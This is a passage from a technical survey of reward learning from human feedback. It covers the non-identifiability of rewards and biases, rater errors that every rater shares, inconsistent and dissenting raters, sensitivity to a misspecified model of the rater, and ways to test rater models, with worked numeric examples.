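The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair also has to specify what counts as irrational, and people's views on that differ between cultures and can change through argument. Behaviour alone doesn't settle these questions, so the sensible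 pair needs extra information.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would already need to know which pair is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, but this doesn't exclude the pair with zero reward, which runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them.

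The conjecture is easier to dispute. If brains compute something like a reward and plan from it, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might do the same, and the sensible pair would be among the simplest. But its mirror image would be only slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the mirror image would be about 1,000 times less likely if it were ten bits longer, but only four times less likely if it were two bits longer. It is also far from clear that brains contain such a reward.

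People constantly distinguish each other's mistakes from their preferences, and often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to learn the rest from data.

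It may also help to know how someone reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. An observer who could read the steps in Alice's reasoning would know which reward she has, but interpreting those steps in a brain is itself hard.

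Irrational choices can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole regardless of the rewards near it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The optimist's choice shows which reward is larger, but only to an observer who already knows the person is an optimist.

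Developers who use RLHF never consider every possible planner. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that whatever raters choose more often is better, which is a noisy version of the second row in the table. This normative assumption gives the developer a definite answer. Richer models of raters relax it to allow for errors, which brings back some of the ambiguity.

### An error that every rater shares

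An invented example shows that one extra number per rater is enough to cause the problem. Suppose that rater i has a bias cᵢ towards longer answers, and chooses according to

Pᵢ(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + cᵢ(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)))

where r is what an answer is really worth to raters and ℓ is its length in hundreds of words. Now add kℓ to r, and subtract k from every cᵢ. The expression inside σ becomes

r(a) + kℓ(a) − r(b) − kℓ(b) + (cᵢ − k)(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))

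The terms with k cancel, so every prediction stays the same. Suppose that a and b differ only in length, and a is 100 words longer. These are two versions of the same model, with k = 1 in the second:

| | Chance of preferring a | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 extra words | – | 0 | 1 |
| Ana's bias | 62% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben's bias | 73% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cara's bias | 82% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

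In version 1, length is worth nothing and all three raters overrate it. In version 2, length is valuable. Ana underrates it, Ben rates it correctly, and Cara overrates it. Both versions fit every vote equally well, and so does a version with any other value of k. If k were 2, all three raters would be underrating length.

Cara's bias is 1.0 higher than Ana's in every version. Comparing raters can therefore reveal how they differ, but not an error they all share. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown bias.

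The difference matters once a system trains on r. In the idealised account of training, with s = 1, version 2 multiplies the odds of producing an answer by about 2.7 for every extra 100 words, while version 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a similar result for any attribute that an answer either has or lacks, such as formatting. The votes determine the difference between any two raters' biases, but not the average bias. As with trust values, this holds only if shared comparisons link all the raters, here through pairs in which only one answer has the attribute.

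Their method, a version of direct preference optimization that learns a bias for each rater, therefore needs another way to set the average bias. By default, the biases start at zero and the language model starts in its original state. In the experiments, training then attributed the shared preference to the biases, so the model stayed close to its original rate of using the attribute. Developers can instead set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision" that the labels don't determine.

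In one test of the method, answers ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated raters favoured some of these names. Ordinary training raised the probability of a favoured name from 0.5 to 0.96, and the method removed 81% to 95% of that increase. On MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 real people, the method removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused.

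The first result is easy to interpret because the researchers planted the bias. In the second, some raters may have wanted longer answers, and the votes can't show how many did. Judged quality didn't fall, which suggests that the extra length added little, as long as the judges weren't biased about length themselves.

Favouring answers that agree with the user is plausibly an error that real raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines what happens when raters favour answers that endorse the user's view over answers that are true. Raters may do this because they favour answers that match their own beliefs, and so reward a user's misconception when they share it. The tendency can affect prompts on both sides of an issue, so including both sides in the data doesn't remove it.

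The same limit applies when one rater's judgment changes with working conditions, which is the subject of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Comparing a rater's votes from the first and eighth hours of a shift might show that tiredness increases the bias towards length, but it wouldn't show how large the bias was in either hour.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from their behaviour, so that researchers wouldn't have to specify them. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One kind of person planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, or had the Naive or Sophisticated form of impatience that Evans and colleagues had modelled. Each kind also had a noisy version,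 making twelve kinds in total.

The network acts as the planner. It takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it predicted the observed actions, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This isn't enough on its own, because a mirror-image planner can also be the same on every map. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

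- **Some rewards are known.** The first algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **People plan nearly optimally.** The second algorithm trains the planner to imitate a simulated perfect planner. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit people's actions.

To score each method, the researchers planned perfectly for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward this earned:

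| Source of the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| Learned using some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. This version predicted people's actions on new maps more accurately than any other, for all twelve kinds of person, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For the perfect planner, its predictive accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-optimal start. A developer who chose the model that best predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that inferred people's goals least accurately.

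Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximates planning. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the first algorithm. When people were biased but not noisy, the exact calculation still earned at least 96% for four of the five kinds of bias, even though it ignored them. But it earned only 8.7% for people whose only fault was noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

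Better networks may reduce this drawback, but they won't remove the need for an extra assumption. The researchers acknowledge that consistent planning is also a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

### What counts as an error?

To call a choice an error, we need a standard for what the rater should have chosen. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the role that raters are supposed to have:

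| Role | What raters do | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Apply the designers' judgment to new cases | Departing from what the designers would have chosen |
| Evidence | Provide information about a fact or a community's views | Getting the fact or the community's views wrong |
| Authority | Help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public | Very little, as long as the view is a reasonable one |

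Each role suggests a different way to choose k in the length example. If raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers can decide how much they themselves value length. If raters provide evidence about which answers inform people best, researchers could test whether readers learn more from longer answers. If raters have authority, their average view might set the standard. The average bias would then be zero by definition, which makes k equal to 1 and selects version 2. (Averaging isn't the only option here, and Coyne says that choosing a way to combine votes under this model requires further moral argument.)

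The raters' role also affects which quality checks make sense. Developers often compare raters' answers with the designers' own, which suits the extension model. They also measure how often raters agree with each other. High agreement is a good sign if there is one right answer, but we shouldn't expect it from raters who represent a divided public.

Coyne finds that developers sometimes mix these roles without saying so. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning their model to their own preferences as researchers, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But some of their instructions simply asked raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. If raters answer this differently, their votes will conflict even when nobody makes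 a mistake.

Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. Raters would provide evidence on whether a medicine dose is correct or a community finds a phrase offensive. They would usually follow the designers on tone, and would have authority over how the system handles political controversies. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, should be based on the designers' choices, the evidence or the public's views.

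### Answers with no settled preference

Some answers reflect no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. One person scored an identical reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification depended on the researchers' interpretation, and this small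 set contained only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

The researchers then studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. The half of raters who were more consistent by this measure gave scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

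The choice of raters can therefore change the labels a lot, but this doesn't show which labels are right. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a general question about privacy a 10 and a request for help with stalking a 90 will look inconsistent, while one who gives both a 90 will look consistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters instead of careful ones.

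In simulations with panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. This suggests that some labels would flip under almost any change of panel. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

The researchers also respond to the suggestion that a richer noise model could account for these inconsistencies. They agree that such models are available, but argue that developers should discard or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, rewrite questions that people misunderstand, and keep genuine disagreements. Developers could find the answers with no preference behind them by asking each rater some questions twice. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add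 about 5% to the cost.

However, repeating questions can't reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test even if the developer meant something else. A group of raters who all overrate length by the same amount every time will also pass.

### The case against treating dissent as error

Methods that score raters by how often they agree with other raters can treat an unusual preference as unreliability. Suppose 80 raters want brief answers, and 20 who are new to the subject want every step explained. If the data contain only comparisons between brief and detailed answers, a model with one shared reward and a trust value for each rater will assign the 20 beginners negative trust, and so count their sincere votes for detailed answers as votes for brief ones.

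Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to consider a minority's preferences when doing so is ethically important. One cause is that designers who want to represent the public borrow methods from the extension model, such as removing outliers or averaging disagreement away as noise. Dissenters may also be right about the facts. Coyne cites the philosophical view that people in a particular social position are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If so, excluding them could make the ratings less accurate as well as less fair.

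Dissent is not always informative. A rater who sincerely approves a dangerous dose of a medicine has still made a mistake. But whether dissenters are mistaken or have different preferences, the pattern of votes could look the same, with a few people consistently disagreeing with everyone else.

### What can settle the question?

Independently verified answers can narrow the possible values of k. Suppose that version 1 of the length model scores an answer 0.4 below one that is 100 words shorter. Adding kℓ to the reward changes this gap to −0.4 + k. If a check shows that the shorter answer is better, k must be below 0.4, which rules out version 2. Other checked pairs could set a lower limit. This method assumes that length has the same value on checked and unchecked questions, which may be false if developers can check only short factual answers. It also assumes that the check measures what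 people want from an answer.

A trusted expert could let us determine k. If we know that Ana has no bias about length, k must be 0.5, so Ben's bias is 0.5 and Cara's is 1.0. But we need evidence other than these votes to identify the expert. Someone who knows the subject well can also still be biased about length, or prefer technical detail that most readers can't use.

Developers could also ask raters to reconsider their choices with more time, or after telling them about the bias. If raters then stop preferring longer answers, their first choices look like errors. This assumes that raters' second choices are better than their first, and that the explanation didn't just push them towards a different answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which arguments about the rational choice led some participants to contradict their earlier views. They also note that philosophers' proposals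 for finding people's real values through reflection have all been underdefined and disputed.

The easiest option is to assume that the majority is right, or that raters' biases average to zero. This needs no new data and always produces an answer, but it assumes that raters don't share an error, which is what is in doubt. In the length example, assuming that biases average to zero selects version 2 even if all three raters are mistaking length for quality.

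## How much damage does a slightly wrong model of the rater do?

Every way of separating errors from preferences relies on assumptions about people, and those assumptions will probably never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of people leads to a mostly accurate reward, but the problem may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

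Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do, such as the routes they take, instead of from their ratings. Evans and colleagues' planner is one example. The results partly carry over to RLHF, because both fields treat behaviour as a series of choices that roughly follow a reward.

### The same error at different probabilities

Suppose careful raters would choose a over b in a certain share of comparisons, but occasional slips raise that share by 0.9 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the slips will fit the wrong reward gap, and the size of the error depends heavily on where the share started (with β = 1):

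| Share choosing a without slips | Share with slips | Change in fitted gap | Change in a's odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.04 | × 1.04 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.10 | × 1.10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | × 10.1 |

The last column uses the idealised account of training with s = 1. In the bottom row, the gap is ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 without slips and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 with them. The probability changes by only 0.009, but the trained system becomes about ten times as likely to produce a instead of b. This matters a lot if a is dangerous medical advice, but hardly at all if a is just slightly clumsy.

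### A tiny bias that reverses the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is nearly right. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's real choices, of the log of the ratio of each choice's real probability to its assumed probability. It is zero if the model is exactly right. For the bottom row of the table, it is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014.

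The first result is discouraging, and it applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded choices and any limit on the divergence between the model and the person, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In a slightly adapted version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and we want to infer their reward parameter θ. If θ is near 0, low numbers bring more reward, and if θ is near 1, high numbers do. The person picks 0.99, so under the standard model we infer that θ is near 1.

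But suppose this person has one odd bias. When θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny range around 0.99, say 10⁻¹⁵ wide. Otherwise, they behave exactly as the model assumes. They pick a number in that range less than once in a million choices, so their behaviour is almost identical to the model's predictions. Yet when they do pick one, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0, and the model infers the opposite.

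Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the recorded choices. A rater who compares two answers also has no continuous range to choose from. But the fitted gap can still be very wrong when one choice is almost certain. If slips raise the chance of an absurd choice from one in a trillion to one in a million, the gap shrinks by 13.8.

### When the damage stays in proportion

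Hong and colleagues' second result is more encouraging. Under two assumptions, they prove that

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, given their true reward. Because the limit applies to the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the error.

The first assumption is that the data would identify a single reward if we knew the true model of the person. The second, called strong log-concavity, is that the log of each choice's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, once a choice starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. This seems natural for simple tastes, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make a chocolate lover more likely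 to choose vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid where moving up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

For a single Bradley–Terry comparison with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of preferring a. If P stays between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is about 22. If P can reach 99%, the multiplier is about 200, and at 99.9% it is about 2,000. The guarantee is therefore very weak for near-certain choices, where the table also showed the largest errors.

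The researchers also derive an upper limit on the divergence for particular biases, such as a wrong discount rate. The discount rate is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so a lower rate means a more short-sighted person. The limit is proportional to the error in the rate, but it can be far too loose to be reassuring. For example, with five possible actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 667.

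Hong and colleagues' experiments went much better than these limits require. They simulated people crossing three 8-by-4 grids, who could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. The model included neither bias and was used to infer the goal's value, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4. As the biases grew, the divergence and the error in the inferred value rose together, and the error did not jump at small divergences.

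The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The model had to infer the pad's position from the moves of simulated players, who either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real people and trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitation network. The inferred position became more accurate as the network's share increased.

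This is good evidence that a small modelling error needn't be catastrophic, but it comes from easy cases. The unknown reward was always a single number, and each improved model was a blend of the wrong model and the correct one. In real research, corrections rarely move a model straight towards the correct one. Suppose raters are impressed by length, which adds 1.0 to the value they give 100 extra words, but are also impatient, which subtracts 0.8. A model that ignores both biases is wrong by only 0.2. A researcher who corrects only the first bias increases the error to 0.8.

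### Irrational people can be easier to read

*Human irrationality*, the source of the optimist-and-hole example, compares the harm from people's biases with the harm from modelling those biases wrongly. It simulates eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. The simulations use 20 small random environments (each with 10 situations and two actions), a 5-by-5 grid with holes and rewards, and a driving task.

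They scored each inference by its log loss, −log of the probability it gave to the true reward. In the random environments, when the model included the person's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting that gave better inferences than perfect rationality. Many other settings made inference harder, so this doesn't mean that biases usually help.

The driving task shows where the advantage comes from. There were four possible rewards, and the driver had to merge into traffic while planning a fixed number of steps ahead. The last column converts each log loss into a typical probability.

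| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The model scored 25% on the most far-sighted driver, the same as guessing among four rewards. It learned almost nothing from this driver, who merged in much the same way whatever the reward. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

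The researchers then had the model wrongly assume that everyone was noisily rational, with β at 10. This did far more harm than the biases themselves. It was sometimes worse than ignoring people's behaviour, which can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With 64 equally likely rewards, ignoring the behaviour gives the true reward a probability of 1.6% and a log loss of 4.2. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong reward and leaves the true one only 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9.

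In the grid, for example, someone who plans at most four steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't consider the larger one further away. A model that assumes they considered both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better.

A roughly correct model of the rater often avoided most of this harm. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still gave better inferences than assuming the rater was noisily rational. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also often better than assuming noisy rationality, when the two forms confused were ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps and discounting the future too steeply.

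These results look much worse for simple models than those of Shah and colleagues, who found that an exact calculation that ignored people's biases usually lost little reward. Both the tasks and the measures differed. A wrong inference reduces reward only if it changes the plan, whereas log loss penalizes misplaced confidence even when the plan would be the same.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

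A model can also be wrong about what people were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this mistake on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among the options available to them, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set of options. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one.

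| Robot's error about the person's options | Was the best option available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row. The average in the last row was high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7.

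In one example of such a disaster, the person can choose only between two long routes through a lot of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot leaves the rejected route out of the options it considers and assumes the person could have taken shorter routes with less lava. The chosen route is the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot infers that the person wants long journeys and lava.

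The robot can't make exactly this mistake if its set includes everything the person considered, because the set then contains at least one option that the person rejected for something better. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a set that is too large. This is safer than leaving options out, but it protects the robot only if the person had at least two options. The shopper noticed only one pack of peanuts, so adding the other to her set misleads the robot.

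Like the shopper, a rater who skims the second of two answers may never consider its main advantage, so developers can know which answers they showed and still be wrong about what the rater compared.

### What standard models can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models of behaviour tolerate when data are unlimited. They show that a model that assumes perfect planning tolerates none, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that such a model did very badly when the only flaw in people's behaviour was noise.

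The noisy planner, which uses β, does much better. Even if β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks every possible policy correctly. The model also finds the best policy for anyone who has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best one in each situation, even if their mistakes don't follow the pattern it assumes.

This does not contradict Xing's example, in which most raters were right about every pair but the standard fit still put B above A. The noisy planner can match any such pattern of behaviour exactly, but no single set of scores could match Xing's votes. Xing's raters also had a different β for each comparison, while Skalse and Abate's result covers one wrong β for all of a person's behaviour.

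None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, or to a wrong belief about how actions change the world. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that this holds however small the error is. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount rate can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

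Suppose we infer someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming a discount factor of 0.99. We could add a reward of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the time of entry, the penalty is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so it cancels the reward and the predicted behaviour stays the same. If the correct discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and entering the room brings a false gain of 10. We could make both numbers a thousand times larger and they would still cancel at 0.99, but the false gain at 0.98 would be 10,000.

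This is a worst-case result, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail their test. A method that prefers simple rewards would probably never infer a reward that includes the payments. They suggest that ruling out rewards with such payments in advance might help, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. The result also matters less for raters who compare two finished answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula for that task has no discount rate.

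### Steady improvement or sudden failure?

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Hong and colleagues measure the error differently, so their limit does not contradict this result.

Suppose 501 raters in 1,000 would prefer a to the alternative, but a slight bias reduces this to 499. At β = 1, the fitted difference in reward between a and the alternative moves from 0.004 to −0.004. This is a tiny error under Hong and colleagues' measure. Skalse and Abate's measure depends only on the ranking, so if this were the only comparison, the error would be the largest possible. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be very close under Hong and colleagues' measure and still lead to opposite behaviour.

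Which measure is more useful depends partly on why the vote was so close. If raters hardly care which answer they get, the reversal does them almost no harm. But they may care a great deal and be unable to see the difference, like the raters who missed a clause in the rental contract. Two votes in 1,000 could then decide an important question the wrong way.

The damage also depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the idealised account of training with s = 1, the reversal changes the odds of a over b only from 1.004 to 0.996. But a system that always produces the higher-scoring answer switches from always producing a to always producing b.

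Horter and colleagues found this kind of switch in a language model. A better AI judge made little difference until it was accurate enough to outweigh the biased majority of labels, and then the error almost disappeared. A developer who stopped improving the judge just below that accuracy might have wrongly concluded that better models of raters don't help.

Better rater models are therefore most likely to steadily improve the learned reward when the data determine a single reward, few choices are nearly certain, and the remaining errors are too small to change which answers score higher. The last condition is the hardest to confirm, because the divergence in Hong and colleagues' limit compares real and predicted choices at the true reward, which developers don't know. Since behaviour alone can't separate bias from preference, a model that predicts every vote correctly may still have a large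 divergence at the true reward.

Skalse and Abate recommend that developers examine learned rewards carefully, combine them with other sources of data, and consider training methods that allow for errors in the reward.

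## Does a richer model of raters make its assumptions easier to check?

A reward model can predict every vote correctly and still be wrong about what raters want, so developers need other ways to check its assumptions. Richer models of raters should make this easier because they turn hidden assumptions into numbers that people can read and dispute, though these numbers don't always measure what their names suggest.

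### The case for named parameters

Suppose a reward model gives Ana a trust value of 0.9 and Ben one of 0.3. An outsider can read a sample of Ben's votes and judge whether he is less careful than Ana. Ben can also object, perhaps by pointing to a contract summary where only he noticed a missing clause. If the developer had used one β for all the votes, Ben would have no individual value to dispute.

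Models with named parameters also make predictions that can turn out wrong. In the earlier comparison, for example, the α and q formulas for an unreliable rater gave accuracies 12 percentage points apart on easy pairs with a gap of 4. A developer could test which formula fits a rater better by setting aside 200 of the rater's votes on pairs with a gap of about 4, because chance would typically change the measured accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

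Arnav Raj's *PEBS* publishes the fitted slopes and offsets along with the code, so outsiders can look for exceptions, such as the one rater with a negative slope.

### The case against

The gap of 4 in that test is estimated in the same fit as the trust values. If the reward network overrates long answers, some pairs will appear to have a large gap when they don't, and a careful rater will seem to make mistakes on easy questions. The developer can interpret the trust value, but not the millions or billions of network weights that help determine it.

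Raj's results show how much the correction's effect can depend on the reward network. In one experiment, he grouped ratings of answers' coherence by prompt instead of by rater and applied the same kind of correction, defining the slopes and offsets the same way for each network. The correction reduced the prediction error by 42% with a reward network built on the language model Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with one built on Llama-3-8B. When he trained the Llama network on ratings of wordiness instead, the correction reduced the error in predicting coherence by 43%, although this result comes from a single training run.

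Raj also scrambled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the answers. Correcting for the raters' offsets still improved predictions, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their scores whatever the answers are like. A model of raters can therefore predict held-out ratings well even when its reward scores are meaningless.

Sometimes it is unclear whose reliability a model is estimating. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability on HelpSteer2, a public dataset that doesn't identify its raters, so it uses each rating's position in the list of ratings as a stand-in for the person who gave it. The method still improved results, and the researchers suggest that the positions may reflect real differences in how people rated. But nobody can check these estimates by asking the raters to rate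 more answers, because the estimates don't belong to any known person.

Models that use an AI judge to identify human error add a second network whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The table compares the main kinds of model:

| Model | Assumption it adds | Data that could test it | What developers must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trust value per rater | A rater is equally reliable on every subject, and reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones | Votes labelled by rater, and some verified answers | Reliability is the same on questions without verified answers |
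| Expertise by question | Expertise changes smoothly between similar questions | Many raters' votes on the same pairs, and verified answers in each subject | How hard everyone finds the unverified questions |
| Slope and offset per rater | Each person's scores follow a stable straight line | Later scores from the same people | The reward model's score measures quality |
| Simulated flawed planner | People's errors take the forms that the researchers listed | Choices by people with known goals | People plan the same way for their own goals |
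| β set by an AI judge | The judge can tell a biased choice from a sincere one | Choices that experts have checked for each bias | The judge's verdict when no expert has checked |
| Spread of scores per output | The two outputs' scores vary independently | Several people's votes on each pair | Whether taste or error caused the spread |
| Hidden variable per rater | A few votes reveal someone's tastes | The same person's votes on randomly assigned prompts | The variable represents tastes and not biases |
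| Bias per rater towards an attribute | Each person's bias is constant | Shared pairs that differ in the attribute | The average bias |

### Asking the same person again

Suppose 75 votes in 100 favour answer a. If 75 people firmly prefer a and 25 firmly prefer b, almost everyone will give the same answer when asked again. If each person only leans towards a, and picks it 75% of the time, their first and second answers will match in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Repeating questions can therefore distinguish disagreement between people from individual inconsistency, as long as people don't remember their first answer.

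In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges where the same person had scored both. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. A model that assumes each rater has one stable reward would have to treat those differences as noise.

A slightly different test is whether people's scores change when a request is reworded. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests and reworded versions of them, and 17% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, which the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, so the true rate could be quite different.

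Both checks miss consistent biases and misreadings. To find the misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about what they think "helpful" means. They also suggest using a statistical method from psychological testing to find questions that two groups answer differently despite having similar views overall.

### Planting a known bias

A developer can also add a bias to the votes and see whether the model finds it. Take the earlier example of three raters who favour longer answers to different degrees, and suppose the model assumes that their biases average to zero. The developer now takes pairs that differ in length by 100 words and switches about 29% of Ana's votes for the shorter answer to the longer one. This raises her bias by 0.5. The table shows what an ideal fit would find, and what it would find if every rater's bias rose by 0.5:

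| | Before | Bias planted in Ana's votes | Bias planted in everyone's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 extra words | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Ana's bias | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Ben's bias | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Cara's bias | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When only Ana's votes change, her estimated bias correctly rises by 0.5 relative to Ben's and Cara's, although some of the error also goes into the estimated value of length. When everyone's votes change, the estimated biases stay the same and the whole error goes into the reward. A developer who tested the model by planting a bias in only one person's votes would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

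Raj planted errors in his data by reversing some scores and adding hostile raters. PEBS still predicted scores better than fitting a separate, unadjusted line to each rater. This is some evidence that the method is stable, but the comparison is fairly easy, since separate lines already predict less accurately when a rater has given few scores.

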